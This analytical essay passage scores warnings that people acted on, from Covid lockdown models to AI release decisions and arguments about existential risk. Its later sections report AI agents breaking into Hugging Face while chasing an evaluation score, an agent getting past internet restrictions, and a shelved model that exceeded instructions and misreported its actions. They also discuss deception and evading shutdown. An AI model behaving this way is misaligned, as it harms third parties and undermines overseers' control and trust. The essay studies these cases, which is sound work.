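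A small reaction would have made a large difference. Report 9 put the average time from one infection to the next at 6.5 days, so there are about seven rounds of infection in a month and a half. If nobody became immune, seven rounds would multiply new infections more than 11,000 times at an R of 3.8, but only 17 times at an R of 1.5.

Governments soon used the estimate to claim credit. *The coronavirus response* cites a report that the Belgian state defended its policy in a legal case by saying that the policy had saved 120,000 lives, or about one Belgian in a hundred.

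### Which measure worked

Flaxman and colleagues also tried to estimate the separate effects of five kinds of measure, and attributed an 81% fall in R to lockdown alone. Their model allowed R to change only on the day that a government introduced a measure. If people had begun to stay at home a few days earlier, the model would still have attributed the effect to government measures.

Critics reran the published code and found an odd result for Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries that had no lockdown. Banning public events was estimated to have reduced R by 71% in Sweden, nearly as much as lockdown did elsewhere, but by less than 2% in the other ten countries. This difference more likely came from the model than from the ban itself, because the model allowed the last measure in each country to have an extra effect of its own. When the critics changed which Swedish measure counted as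 the last, the large effect moved to that measure.

European governments introduced their measures within days of one another, so the separate effects can't be told apart. The critics accepted that the measures together had slowed the virus, and objected only to the estimates of their separate effects. Flaxman and colleagues had themselves said that the other measures came too close together to tell apart, but they made an exception for lockdown. The critics' results make that exception very doubtful. Adding more countries does not automatically solve the problem. Mader and Rüttenauer (2022), in *The Effects of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 Mortality*, note that first-wave measures varied too little in their timing for robust estimates.

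### People who did not wait for orders

R fell below 1 in Sweden too. The Swedish government restricted gatherings and moved older students to online teaching, but relied far more on advice than its neighbours did. Swedes evidently cut their contacts a great deal without a stay-at-home order.

The study discussed in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021) compared Sweden and South Korea, which did not order people to stay at home or close businesses, with eight countries that did. Growth in cases slowed significantly in nine of the ten countries, including the two with milder measures. The researchers found no clear additional benefit from the stricter measures. This is evidence against a very large extra effect, but it does not rule out a smaller one. Sweden and South Korea also differed from the other countries in ways besides their laws.

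Sweden can serve, imperfectly, as a comparison case without lockdown, but not as one without the warning, because Swedes heard the warning too. Participants in the lockdown debate often miss this distinction. A critic who says that people would have stayed at home anyway disputes that the law saved lives, but also concedes that people had reason to stay at home and that many did, which makes the warning look better. It also means that the deaths in an unmitigated scenario measure neither what the law prevented nor what the warning prevented.

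How much difference Report 9 made depends on what Britons would have done without it. They had already seen television pictures of Italian hospitals, and they would soon have seen the same in London. Without the report they would probably still have reacted, but later. The report may have sped up their reaction by only a few days, but a few days matter a great deal when infections are doubling.

### The dispute over 23,000 deaths

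The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry made a claim of this kind in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* calls the four UK governments' response "too little, too late". The UK government announced voluntary measures on 16 March 2020 and a lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry found that lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that about 23,000 fewer people would then have died in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48%. It also thought that if voluntary restrictions had begun sooner, lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

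In February 2026 Ed Humpherson, director general of the Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the inquiry's executive summary was wrong to say that modelling had "established" this reduction. He had also learned from Neil Ferguson, who gave the evidence, that the model had moved the voluntary measures a week earlier as well as the lockdown. The summary had therefore credited the lockdown with the combined effect of both, much as the European model had done.

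The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in his reply (*Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*) that the word "established" was too definitive. He maintained that the finding about timing was based on all the evidence and still stood.

A simple calculation supports him on the direction of the effect. If infections double every five days, a response that begins a week earlier meets an epidemic 2.6 times smaller, and if everything afterwards goes the same way, 62% fewer people die. This claim is much safer than the 3.1 million estimate because it needs only the growth rate, which researchers can estimate from the weeks before the response, and doesn't require anyone to imagine a country that never reacts.

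The weak point is the assumption that "everything afterwards goes the same way". People obeyed the March lockdown partly because they were frightened by deaths, most of which had not happened a week earlier. With an earlier lockdown, they might have complied less or tired of it sooner. The calculation also covers only the first wave. BBC News pointed out that the inquiry did not suggest an earlier lockdown would have reduced total deaths over the whole pandemic.

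### Models that change the epidemic

The philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen and colleagues argued in 2021 that Report 9 may have changed the epidemic by influencing scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour. Such influence can make a model's predictions wrong, but they suggested that a model can also succeed by changing the course of the epidemic for the better. Harel dislikes the usual name for this influence, "performativity", because he thinks such labels draw attention away from the people who react.

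Someone who issues a warning can reasonably aim to change behaviour, but that can't be the only standard for judging the warning. The swine flu warning led 45 million people to get vaccinated, but their response did not make the hazard real. If a programming error in a model produced an alarming forecast that led people to take useful precautions, the model would have done good by accident and would be a poor guide to the next epidemic.

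Robert Northcott argued in 2022 that philosophers give these feedback effects too much weight. He thinks fragility is the greater difficulty, because the causal relations that a forecaster relies on hold in one place or month and fail in another, whether or not anybody has read the forecast. The pandemic forecasts partly support him, since the estimates of Ebola's R and the Israeli forecasts of critical illness would have caused trouble even if the models had never been published. But feedback still matters when scoring a warning, because the forecaster has missed something if R changes because of the weather, but may have missed nothing if it changes because people read the forecast.

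### Did preparation help?

Experts had been warning of pandemics for decades before Covid-19, and preparedness is a response to such warnings. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both then had a very bad pandemic, and many people concluded that the index was worthless.

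The early studies seemed to agree. Najmul Haider and colleagues reported in 2020 that neither this index nor a similar evaluation by the World Health Organization was correlated with how quickly countries detected the virus or how many people it killed. In 2022 a much larger *Lancet* study of 177 countries also found no clear link between preparedness scores and infections or deaths. It did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another.

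These comparisons face the same difficulties as a clinical risk score in a hospital where doctors choose whom to treat. A country with good laboratories detects more of its Covid deaths, so preparation can make its record look worse. Rich countries score well, but they also have older populations. Report 9 assumed that Covid would kill 9.3% of infected people over 80 but only 0.03% of those in their twenties, a roughly 300-fold difference. A young country with no preparation could easily have a lower death rate than an old one that did everything right.

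In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues tried to remove both distortions. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected, and adjusted them for each country's age structure. With these changes, countries with higher scores on the index tended to have lower mortality, though the United States still did much worse than its score suggested. This comparison is fairer than the early ones, but the estimates of excess deaths for countries with poor records come from models, and well-prepared countries differ from others in wealth and much else. On balance, the evidence now suggests that preparation helped, but it is too weak to show by how much.

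The indices also measured a country's capacity to respond, but not whether its leaders would use it in time. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that decision-makers failed to recognise the threat in early 2020, and that a widespread belief that the country was well prepared had made this failure worse. A reassuring forecast can also be self-negating if the people it reassures stop taking precautions.

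## Scoring AI warnings that developers acted on

AI developers can come closer to testing what would have happened without their precautions than a government can, because a government cannot repeat an epidemic without its measures. Developers usually respond to a warning by withholding a model or adding safeguards, and they can undo either response by releasing the model later or letting researchers test it with the safeguards switched off.

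### GPT-2, withheld and then released

In February 2019 the research company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could often continue a given opening coherently for a page. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. It published only a much smaller version of the model and called this decision an experiment.

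This warning was vaguer than the dam engineer's, with no date, probability or estimate of the damage. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that month about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. Jack Clark, a member of the team behind the announcement, later accepted part of this criticism. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that he and his colleagues had compared synthetic news articles with real ones, but had no experiment to support their claim about impersonation.

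OpenAI's release schedule made the warning easier to test. The company published the model in four sizes, each larger than the last, in February, May, August and November 2019. In August it said that malicious use of the third could still change its plan to publish the fourth. Each release lifted part of the restriction that the warning had prompted, so observers could watch for harm. The absence of harm from the full model was uninformative while the model stayed private, but once anyone could download it in November, each month without harm was evidence against the warning.

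According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI staff monitored forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, mostly from people who seemed to know little about machine learning, but nobody who had begun writing the code. They admitted that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

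GPT-2 could do much of what OpenAI had feared. OpenAI reported that people surveyed by Cornell University researchers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing, and it produced propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. But few people had both the wish and the skill to use it this way. Clark thinks he and his colleagues had imagined misusers who were as skilled and well funded as OpenAI, whereas misuse spread only after companies built interfaces that anyone could use.

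OpenAI had hoped that the nine-month delay would give people time to prepare. If preparation prevented the harm, defenders should have been stopping many attempts at misuse, but OpenAI's monitors saw hardly any. The delay also did little to keep the technology out of reach, because students at Brown University published a similar model and other developers had released larger ones by November.

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* suggests that these alternatives are part of the reason the feared harms never appeared. They can explain why releasing GPT-2 made little difference, but if several such models were available and hardly anyone misused any of them, the warning looks worse. Clark suspects, but cannot show, that withholding GPT-2 even increased the number of copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. If he is right, the remedy efficacy was negative.

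Five years after the announcement, Clark wrote that everything on the list had happened, but mostly with much better systems, later than he had expected and with less serious effects. The most disruptive use, producing low-grade text to make money, was not on the list. It would be generous to call this a vindication, because the warning had no deadline and mostly came true through systems far more capable than the one OpenAI withheld.

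The evidence therefore undermines OpenAI's statement as a warning about GPT-2, though it supports the statement's forecast of the kinds of misuse that language models would eventually face. That support doesn't extend to the timing or severity of the misuse.

### AI fakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk, and said that AI was amplifying false information that "could destabilize societies". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* quotes this warning and contrasts it with its writers' earlier prediction that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse.

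They examined every case in a list that the magazine *WIRED* had compiled of AI-made political content in that year's elections around the world. For each case, they asked what the AI was used for and what similar content would have cost without it. About half of the 78 cases were not meant to deceive anyone, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. They were judging their own prediction, which is a reason for caution, but *WIRED* had chosen the cases. Bruce Schneier wrote in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* that the findings fitted his analysis.

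Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, used a separate database of incidents and also found that only a fraction of the political deepfakes in circulation were deceptive, even at election time. Both counts leave out any fake so convincing that nobody exposed it. But the World Economic Forum had warned of destabilised societies, which would have been hard to miss even if some fakes were never exposed.

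The response to the warnings could explain the gap, and the best evidence for this is a recorded phone call that American voters received in January 2024. It used a fake version of President Biden's voice, which a street magician had made in 20 minutes for $1. According to PolitiFact, the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and the incident stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The penalties may well have deterred other consultants. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote a candidate, to limit their legal and reputational risks.

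So fear of the consequences probably reduced the number of deceptive fakes. It is less clear how much of that fear was a response to the warnings, since politicians could sue for defamation, and consultants could lose clients, long before anyone worried about deepfakes. Fear of a fine also does little to deter someone posting anonymously from another country.

A bigger problem for the credit claim is that people who wanted to mislead voters had plenty of material without AI. Two of the main false stories late in the American campaign were that immigrants were eating pets and that the federal disaster agency was mishandling hurricane relief. Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven the spread of either. If liars could do without AI so easily, rules against AI fakes can't have been what protected voters from widespread lies.

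The warning that AI fakes would disrupt the 2024 elections is therefore undermined, but that verdict does not cover slower harm. Daniel Schiff, who worked on the database study, told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility and making misleading impressions of candidates stick. Neither the number of fakes nor the absence of an election-day crisis measures that harm.

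### Testing biological misuse with the safeguards off

Another warning is that language models could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. Developers acted on it before they had evidence of harm. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT agent that July. In their system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests, Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its model had crossed the danger threshold, and OpenAI described its decision as precautionary. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones.

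The absence of an attack since then is almost no evidence either way, because biological attacks are so rare that a quiet year was very likely with or without the safeguards. But researchers can switch the classifiers off for a few people in a laboratory while everyone else remains protected, which gives them an unprotected comparison that ozone chemists never had.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial so far. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the classifiers off. The participants attempted tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence,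 in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers used a harmless virus and gave no technical instruction. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
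| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Rate the researchers had assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell-growing task alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from the models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter to multiplying them by 2.6. The forecasters had expected a ratio of 2.25 (27 divided by 12), which is inside that range. They were badly wrong about how many people would succeed, but the trial does not show that they were wrong about how much the models would help.

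Four successes against five are about 2.6 times as probable if the models made no difference as if they doubled the success rate. This likelihood ratio gives each hypothesis the underlying success rate that best fits the results. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability of doubling at about 28%, which is a real shift but too small to rely on heavily.

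There were some signs of a smaller effect. People with the models did better at growing cells (p = 0.059), but with four separate tasks, chance alone would produce at least one result that good about one time in five. People with the models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

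The participants' experience helps explain why the effect was not larger. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not easily tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because much laboratory skill is easier to show than to describe.

### Capability is not the harm

The trial tested an intermediate prediction, that language models make novices better at laboratory work. The models would have to do this before they could make novices dangerous. But people had warned of an attack, and an attacker would also need a motive, materials, a laboratory and the ability to join the steps together. Hong and colleagues supplied a stocked laboratory and set the tasks separately, so even a large improvement would not have shown that an attack was likely.

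The trial may also have understated what the models could do. Even with its classifier turned off, a model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, although refusals are less likely on harmless tasks. Participants had four hours of instruction in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. A determined person might practise more. But participants who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells.

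The companies that make the models were involved in the research. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, provided part of the funding and had a representative on the advisory board, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design and run the study. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the design. They also registered their main measure before the trial began and settled the analysis before they knew who was in which group, which made it hard for anyone to influence the result. It is also unclear which result a developer would prefer, since a small effect would help sales and a large one would make the safeguards look justified.

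The trial undermines the claim that mid-2025 models would make novices several times better at this work, though a modest improvement is still possible. It leaves the warning of an attack unscored and doesn't establish how dangerous later models are. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

None of this shows that the precautions of 2025 were a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack would cost $100 billion and that safeguards costing $10 million a year would halve its probability. The safeguards would be worth the money if the annual chance of an attack without them was above 0.02%. A trial with 153 people and nine successes cannot show that the risk was lower than that.

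### Claude Mythos and two quiet months

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* describes this as the first such decision by a major developer since GPT-2. Anthropic feared that attackers would use the model to find and exploit software flaws. It gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others so they could find the flaws first.

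Anthropic published much more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. According to The Decoder, the model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. These are Anthropic's own figures, but a program's maintainers can check whether a reported flaw exists. Some maintainers had also noticed the trend themselves. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that AI-generated reports of flaws had been laughably bad until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good.

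Two months later the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, pointed out that the world had not ended and that Anthropic had now added some guardrails and put Mythos on sale, which he took as a sign that the alarm had been overblown. But during those months only selected organisations had the model, and they were using it to repair software. We would expect two quiet months whether the warning was right or wrong, so they are hardly evidence. The release also did not recreate the situation that Anthropic had warned of, because the guardrails were a response to the danger.

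Marcus also observes that Anthropic's valuation rose after the warning. That is a good reason to want evidence from outside the company, but it does not affect whether a 27-year-old flaw existed. The flaws are the same kind of evidence as the date errors that programmers found before 2000. They support the warning about what the model can do, but they do not test the warning about how much damage attackers would have done with it.

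### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was also less likely to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk that the model would exceed its instructions.

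This is the hardest kind of decision to score. OpenAI did not predict any particular disaster, so there is no date or scale to check against events. OpenAI never released the model to the public, so the absence of harm from it is no evidence either way. Most of the published evidence comes from one official's remarks to the *Wall Street Journal*. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but does not name them.

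OpenAI gave up a product weeks before it was due to launch, so it probably believed that something was wrong with the product. That makes the decision more persuasive than a warning that only brings publicity, but OpenAI could still have been mistaken.

An outside test of a related model offers some help. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. The institute ran the model in simulated computer networks with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. The model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it could tell that the setting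 was simulated.

These results give some indirect support to OpenAI's claim about the shelved model's behaviour, because they make it more believable that the next model in the series would also exceed its instructions. They are not results for GPT-6.1 Astra itself. They also came from simulations, so they show how a model behaved in a test, not what it would have done to anyone's computers. Whether releasing the shelved model would have caused harm remains unscored.

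If OpenAI corrects the faults and releases a later version, and nothing goes wrong, critics could say that the fuss was unnecessary and OpenAI could say that the corrections worked. People could argue about this indefinitely, as they can about a repaired dam. The GPT-2 warning avoided this problem because OpenAI eventually published the model it had warned about. OpenAI could make the GPT-6.1 Astra warning easier to judge without publishing the model, by naming the two evaluations and letting outside researchers repeat them on the original version.

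## Judging the case for existential risk from AI by its predictions

The case for existential risk is about systems that nobody has built yet, whereas the warnings about GPT-2, election fakes and biological misuse concerned systems that already existed or soon would. Its advocates expect developers to create AI far more capable than any human, usually called superintelligence. They argue that training will give it goals that nobody chose and nobody can reliably detect. Whatever those goals are, the system will achieve them more easily if it has more resources and if nobody can switch it off, so it will tend to seek both. This tendency is known as instrumental convergence. They conclude that the system will take control from humans and probably kill them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state this conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

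That title is a conditional warning without a date. Until somebody builds a superintelligence, the condition is false, so the absence of a catastrophe neither supports nor refutes it. If the warning came true, nobody would be alive to assess it. A useful assessment therefore has to include the other predictions that people draw from the same theory.

| Prediction | Could a response have prevented it? | Do sceptics expect it too? |
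|---|---|---|
| AI kills humanity or permanently takes control | Yes | No |
| Before that, AI systems deceive people and act outside their instructions | Partly, because developers train systems not to | Some do, but they expect developers to fix it |
| AI capabilities advance quickly | Yes, if people slow development, but a slowdown leaves records | Many do |
| Companies and governments react too weakly | The prediction is about the response itself | Mostly not |

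Precautions can explain why a predicted catastrophe did not happen, but they do not excuse a wrong forecast of how people would react. A successful prediction supports the case for existential risk from AI only to the extent that sceptics expected a different outcome.

The fullest rival account is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, with effects that spread over decades while people stay in control. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, the most speculative risk they discuss.

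### Deception and acting outside instructions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop over the next few years. In the story, a leading model of late 2025 often tells researchers what they want to hear, and in a few rigged demonstrations it hides evidence that it failed at a task. But the story has no incidents in ordinary use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024.

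In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked the story against events and judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on schedule. For this passage, it discussed only a possible counterexample to the reassuring part, an episode in 2025 when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The group was unsure whether to count the episode because users had partly prompted it.

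Even a clear success would have proved little, because deception by AI models was already known. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Prospect, "We're catching our AIs lying". Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in 2025 that testers had already observed some deception in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem, while Kokotajlo sees a sign of something much worse.

Forecasts from 2023 make a better test, because both sides wrote down probabilities for the same events. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters" with excellent records at predicting world events. After eight weeks of discussion, the median member of the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.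 Both groups also gave probabilities for events by 2030.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| A developer tries to disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million because it sought power | 30% | 5% |
| Peer-reviewed research contains at least four examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence | 65% | 14% |

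The most striking relevant event so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but hundreds of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated and judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

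This is stronger evidence than a rigged demonstration, because the victim was a real company. It also fits badly with part of the rival account. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss agents trained to maximise a single score, such as one that circled in a boat-racing game to collect points instead of finishing the race. They expected such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the open-ended real world. The Hugging Face agents were also pursuing a score, and they were dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a system would have to prove reliable in less critical settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions, but the harm in July came from a test.

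But the incident doesn't show that AI systems will try to seize lasting power. The agents broke into a company to learn how a test works, which is far less than trying to take over the world, and OpenAI later moved to contain them, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The break-in also doesn't settle the first question in the table, which requires evidence of three abilities together. It supports the claim that capable agents can cause serious harm while pursuing a goal in ways nobody intended, but it is much weaker evidence that they would kill everyone.

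### Grading the pace of progress

*AI 2027* made numerical predictions, so it is easier to grade than most warnings. The AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a development predicted to be ten months away would take about fifteen months to arrive.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% by mid-2025 on a test of software repairs | 74.5% |
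| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |

The overall figure depends on the method of averaging. Averaging within each category first gives 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower range because seven of the fifteen individual predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. This choice made the group's forecast look worse, which is reassuring because the group was grading itself.

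Other grades are harder to interpret. Progress in the length of coding task that a model can complete was at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with the group's central forecast, but 66% when compared with a graph that the group had published with an error in it. The forecast of how much AI speeds up research on AI software also scored poorly. In an exchange at Second Thoughts, a member of the team explained that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting level.

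In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. The update left out some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores that had been a clear miss, so part of the increase may come from the change in what was counted. The project also conceded that China had not merged its AI projects as the story described, and that the story's worst numerical miss was public concern about AI, which had not grown on the survey measure the project had chosen.

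The pauses of 2026 cannot explain the slow progress of 2025. But critics should not treat every wrong detail in AI 2027 as a failed forecast, because a story with dozens of details is almost certain to get some wrong. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the story, says he and his co-writers wanted it to be as plausible as possible given how detailed it was.

In 2021 Kokotajlo also published a forecast of the following five years, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises. He expected AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022, and he expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not come. The praise comes from someone who helped write *AI 2027*, and people tend to remember a forecaster who did well and forget the many who did not. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several enthusiasts who expected far too much,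 including Elon Musk, who had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then.

More importantly, fast progress hardly distinguishes the two sides. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Forecasters who agree about test scores can also disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that some people expect human-level AI to arrive late because they think such tests are a poor guide to it, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. *AI 2027*'s record is therefore a reason to take its dates seriously, but it is weak evidence that AI will have harmful goals.

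### A forecast that names its condition

The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update is a good example of stating a condition in advance. Its forecasts apply only if AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible", without, for instance, government intervention to slow it down. The group admitted that it had previously been unclear about this. Its supporting documents had implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The group can therefore fairly use the condition to excuse failed forecasts made from the update onwards, but not older ones.

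One of these forecasts is for an "automated coder", an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The simplest version of the calculation starts from how much AI speeds up programmers today. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI makes them twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

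This can be checked before 2028. If the estimates are right, programmers should be working three times as fast after five months and five times as fast after ten. But the speed-up is hard to measure. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought this was an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported about four times in a survey. Unless the forecasters choose a measure now, each side will be able to pick one that suits it later.

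The condition also limits how much delay a pause can excuse. If the leading companies stop training for two months, that can fairly explain why the automated coder arrives two months late, but not why it arrives three years late. If the companies' rivals kept working during the pause, even two months would be too much to excuse.

### What the absence of a catastrophe would show

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives the case for existential risk a probability of 0.3. The chance of a catastrophe by a set date is 0.5 if the case is right and nobody takes precautions, and 0.01 if the case is wrong. The date passes without a catastrophe.

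Without precautions, the probability that the case was right falls to

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.99) = 0.18.

If precautions removed 80% of the risk, the chance of a catastrophe was 0.1 even if the case was right, so the absence of a catastrophe lowers the probability that the case is right only to 0.28.

| Share of the risk that precautions removed | Probability that the case was right, after no catastrophe |
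|---|---|
| None | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.28 |

The result can look like the work of precautions when it has another cause. If nobody has built a superintelligence by the date, the catastrophe that the theory describes could not have happened, whether the theory was right or wrong. The probability would then stay at 0.3 if everyone had thought a superintelligence equally likely to arrive by the date. The late arrival would still count against anyone who had forecast an early one.

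For the same reason, humanity's survival through 2025 and 2026 is almost worthless as evidence. Few people who make the case expected the systems of those years to cause a catastrophe. *AI 2027* placed the rapid advance to superintelligence in 2027.

### Whether the precautions so far could remove 80% of the risk

After the Hugging Face attack, AI companies published apologies and also paused some of their work. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic reported that month that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would pause most work in which its most capable models use tools, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional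 safeguards.

These were costly decisions, and they refute the claim that AI companies would never stop for safety reasons. But they fall far short of justifying an efficacy of 80%. They were voluntary pauses by individual companies, mostly lasting weeks, and they dealt with existing systems, while the case for existential risk is about far more capable ones. The classifiers that companies introduced in 2025 block users who ask for dangerous help, but they do nothing about a system with dangerous goals of its own.

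The 2023 study gives some idea of what people who take the risk seriously would consider an effective response. It asked them to imagine an enforced international agreement that stopped AI research for at least six months. The median concerned participant put the risk at 9% if this happened and about 22% if it did not, which makes it 59% lower with the agreement. For a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most experts accepted, the figures were 2% and 24%, or 92% lower with the solution. These differences also reflect whatever else such an event would tell participants about the world, so they don't measure the effect of the pause or the solution alone. Nobody has agreed to an international pause, and even this group's figure for one falls short of 80%.

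A defender might reply that the companies used the pauses to develop safeguards that will also work on later systems. That is possible and testable. If the safeguards work, agents should break out less often when testers repeat the same tests, even as the agents become more capable. The September incident is discouraging because it came after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, but one incident is weak evidence of how often agents break out.

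With the invented figures, someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the present precautions remove 80% of the risk, and a nine-in-ten chance that they do nothing, should end up at 0.19, which is hardly different from 0.18. So the precautions taken so far would not do much to excuse the prediction if the catastrophe does not happen. Governments could still adopt much stronger precautions before the date, and the estimate would then have to change.

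### An excuse for every outcome

Critics make the serious complaint that, given how people defend the case, it is hard to see what would ever count against it. If AI systems deceive their testers, defenders say that the theory predicted this. If the systems behave well, defenders can say that a really dangerous system would behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as the view that deceptive alignment is "a ticking time bomb". If no catastrophe comes, defenders can credit the precautions or say that the systems were not yet powerful enough. One sceptic in the 2023 study accused the concerned group of "gaming out doom-loop scenarios" and pointed to Y2K.

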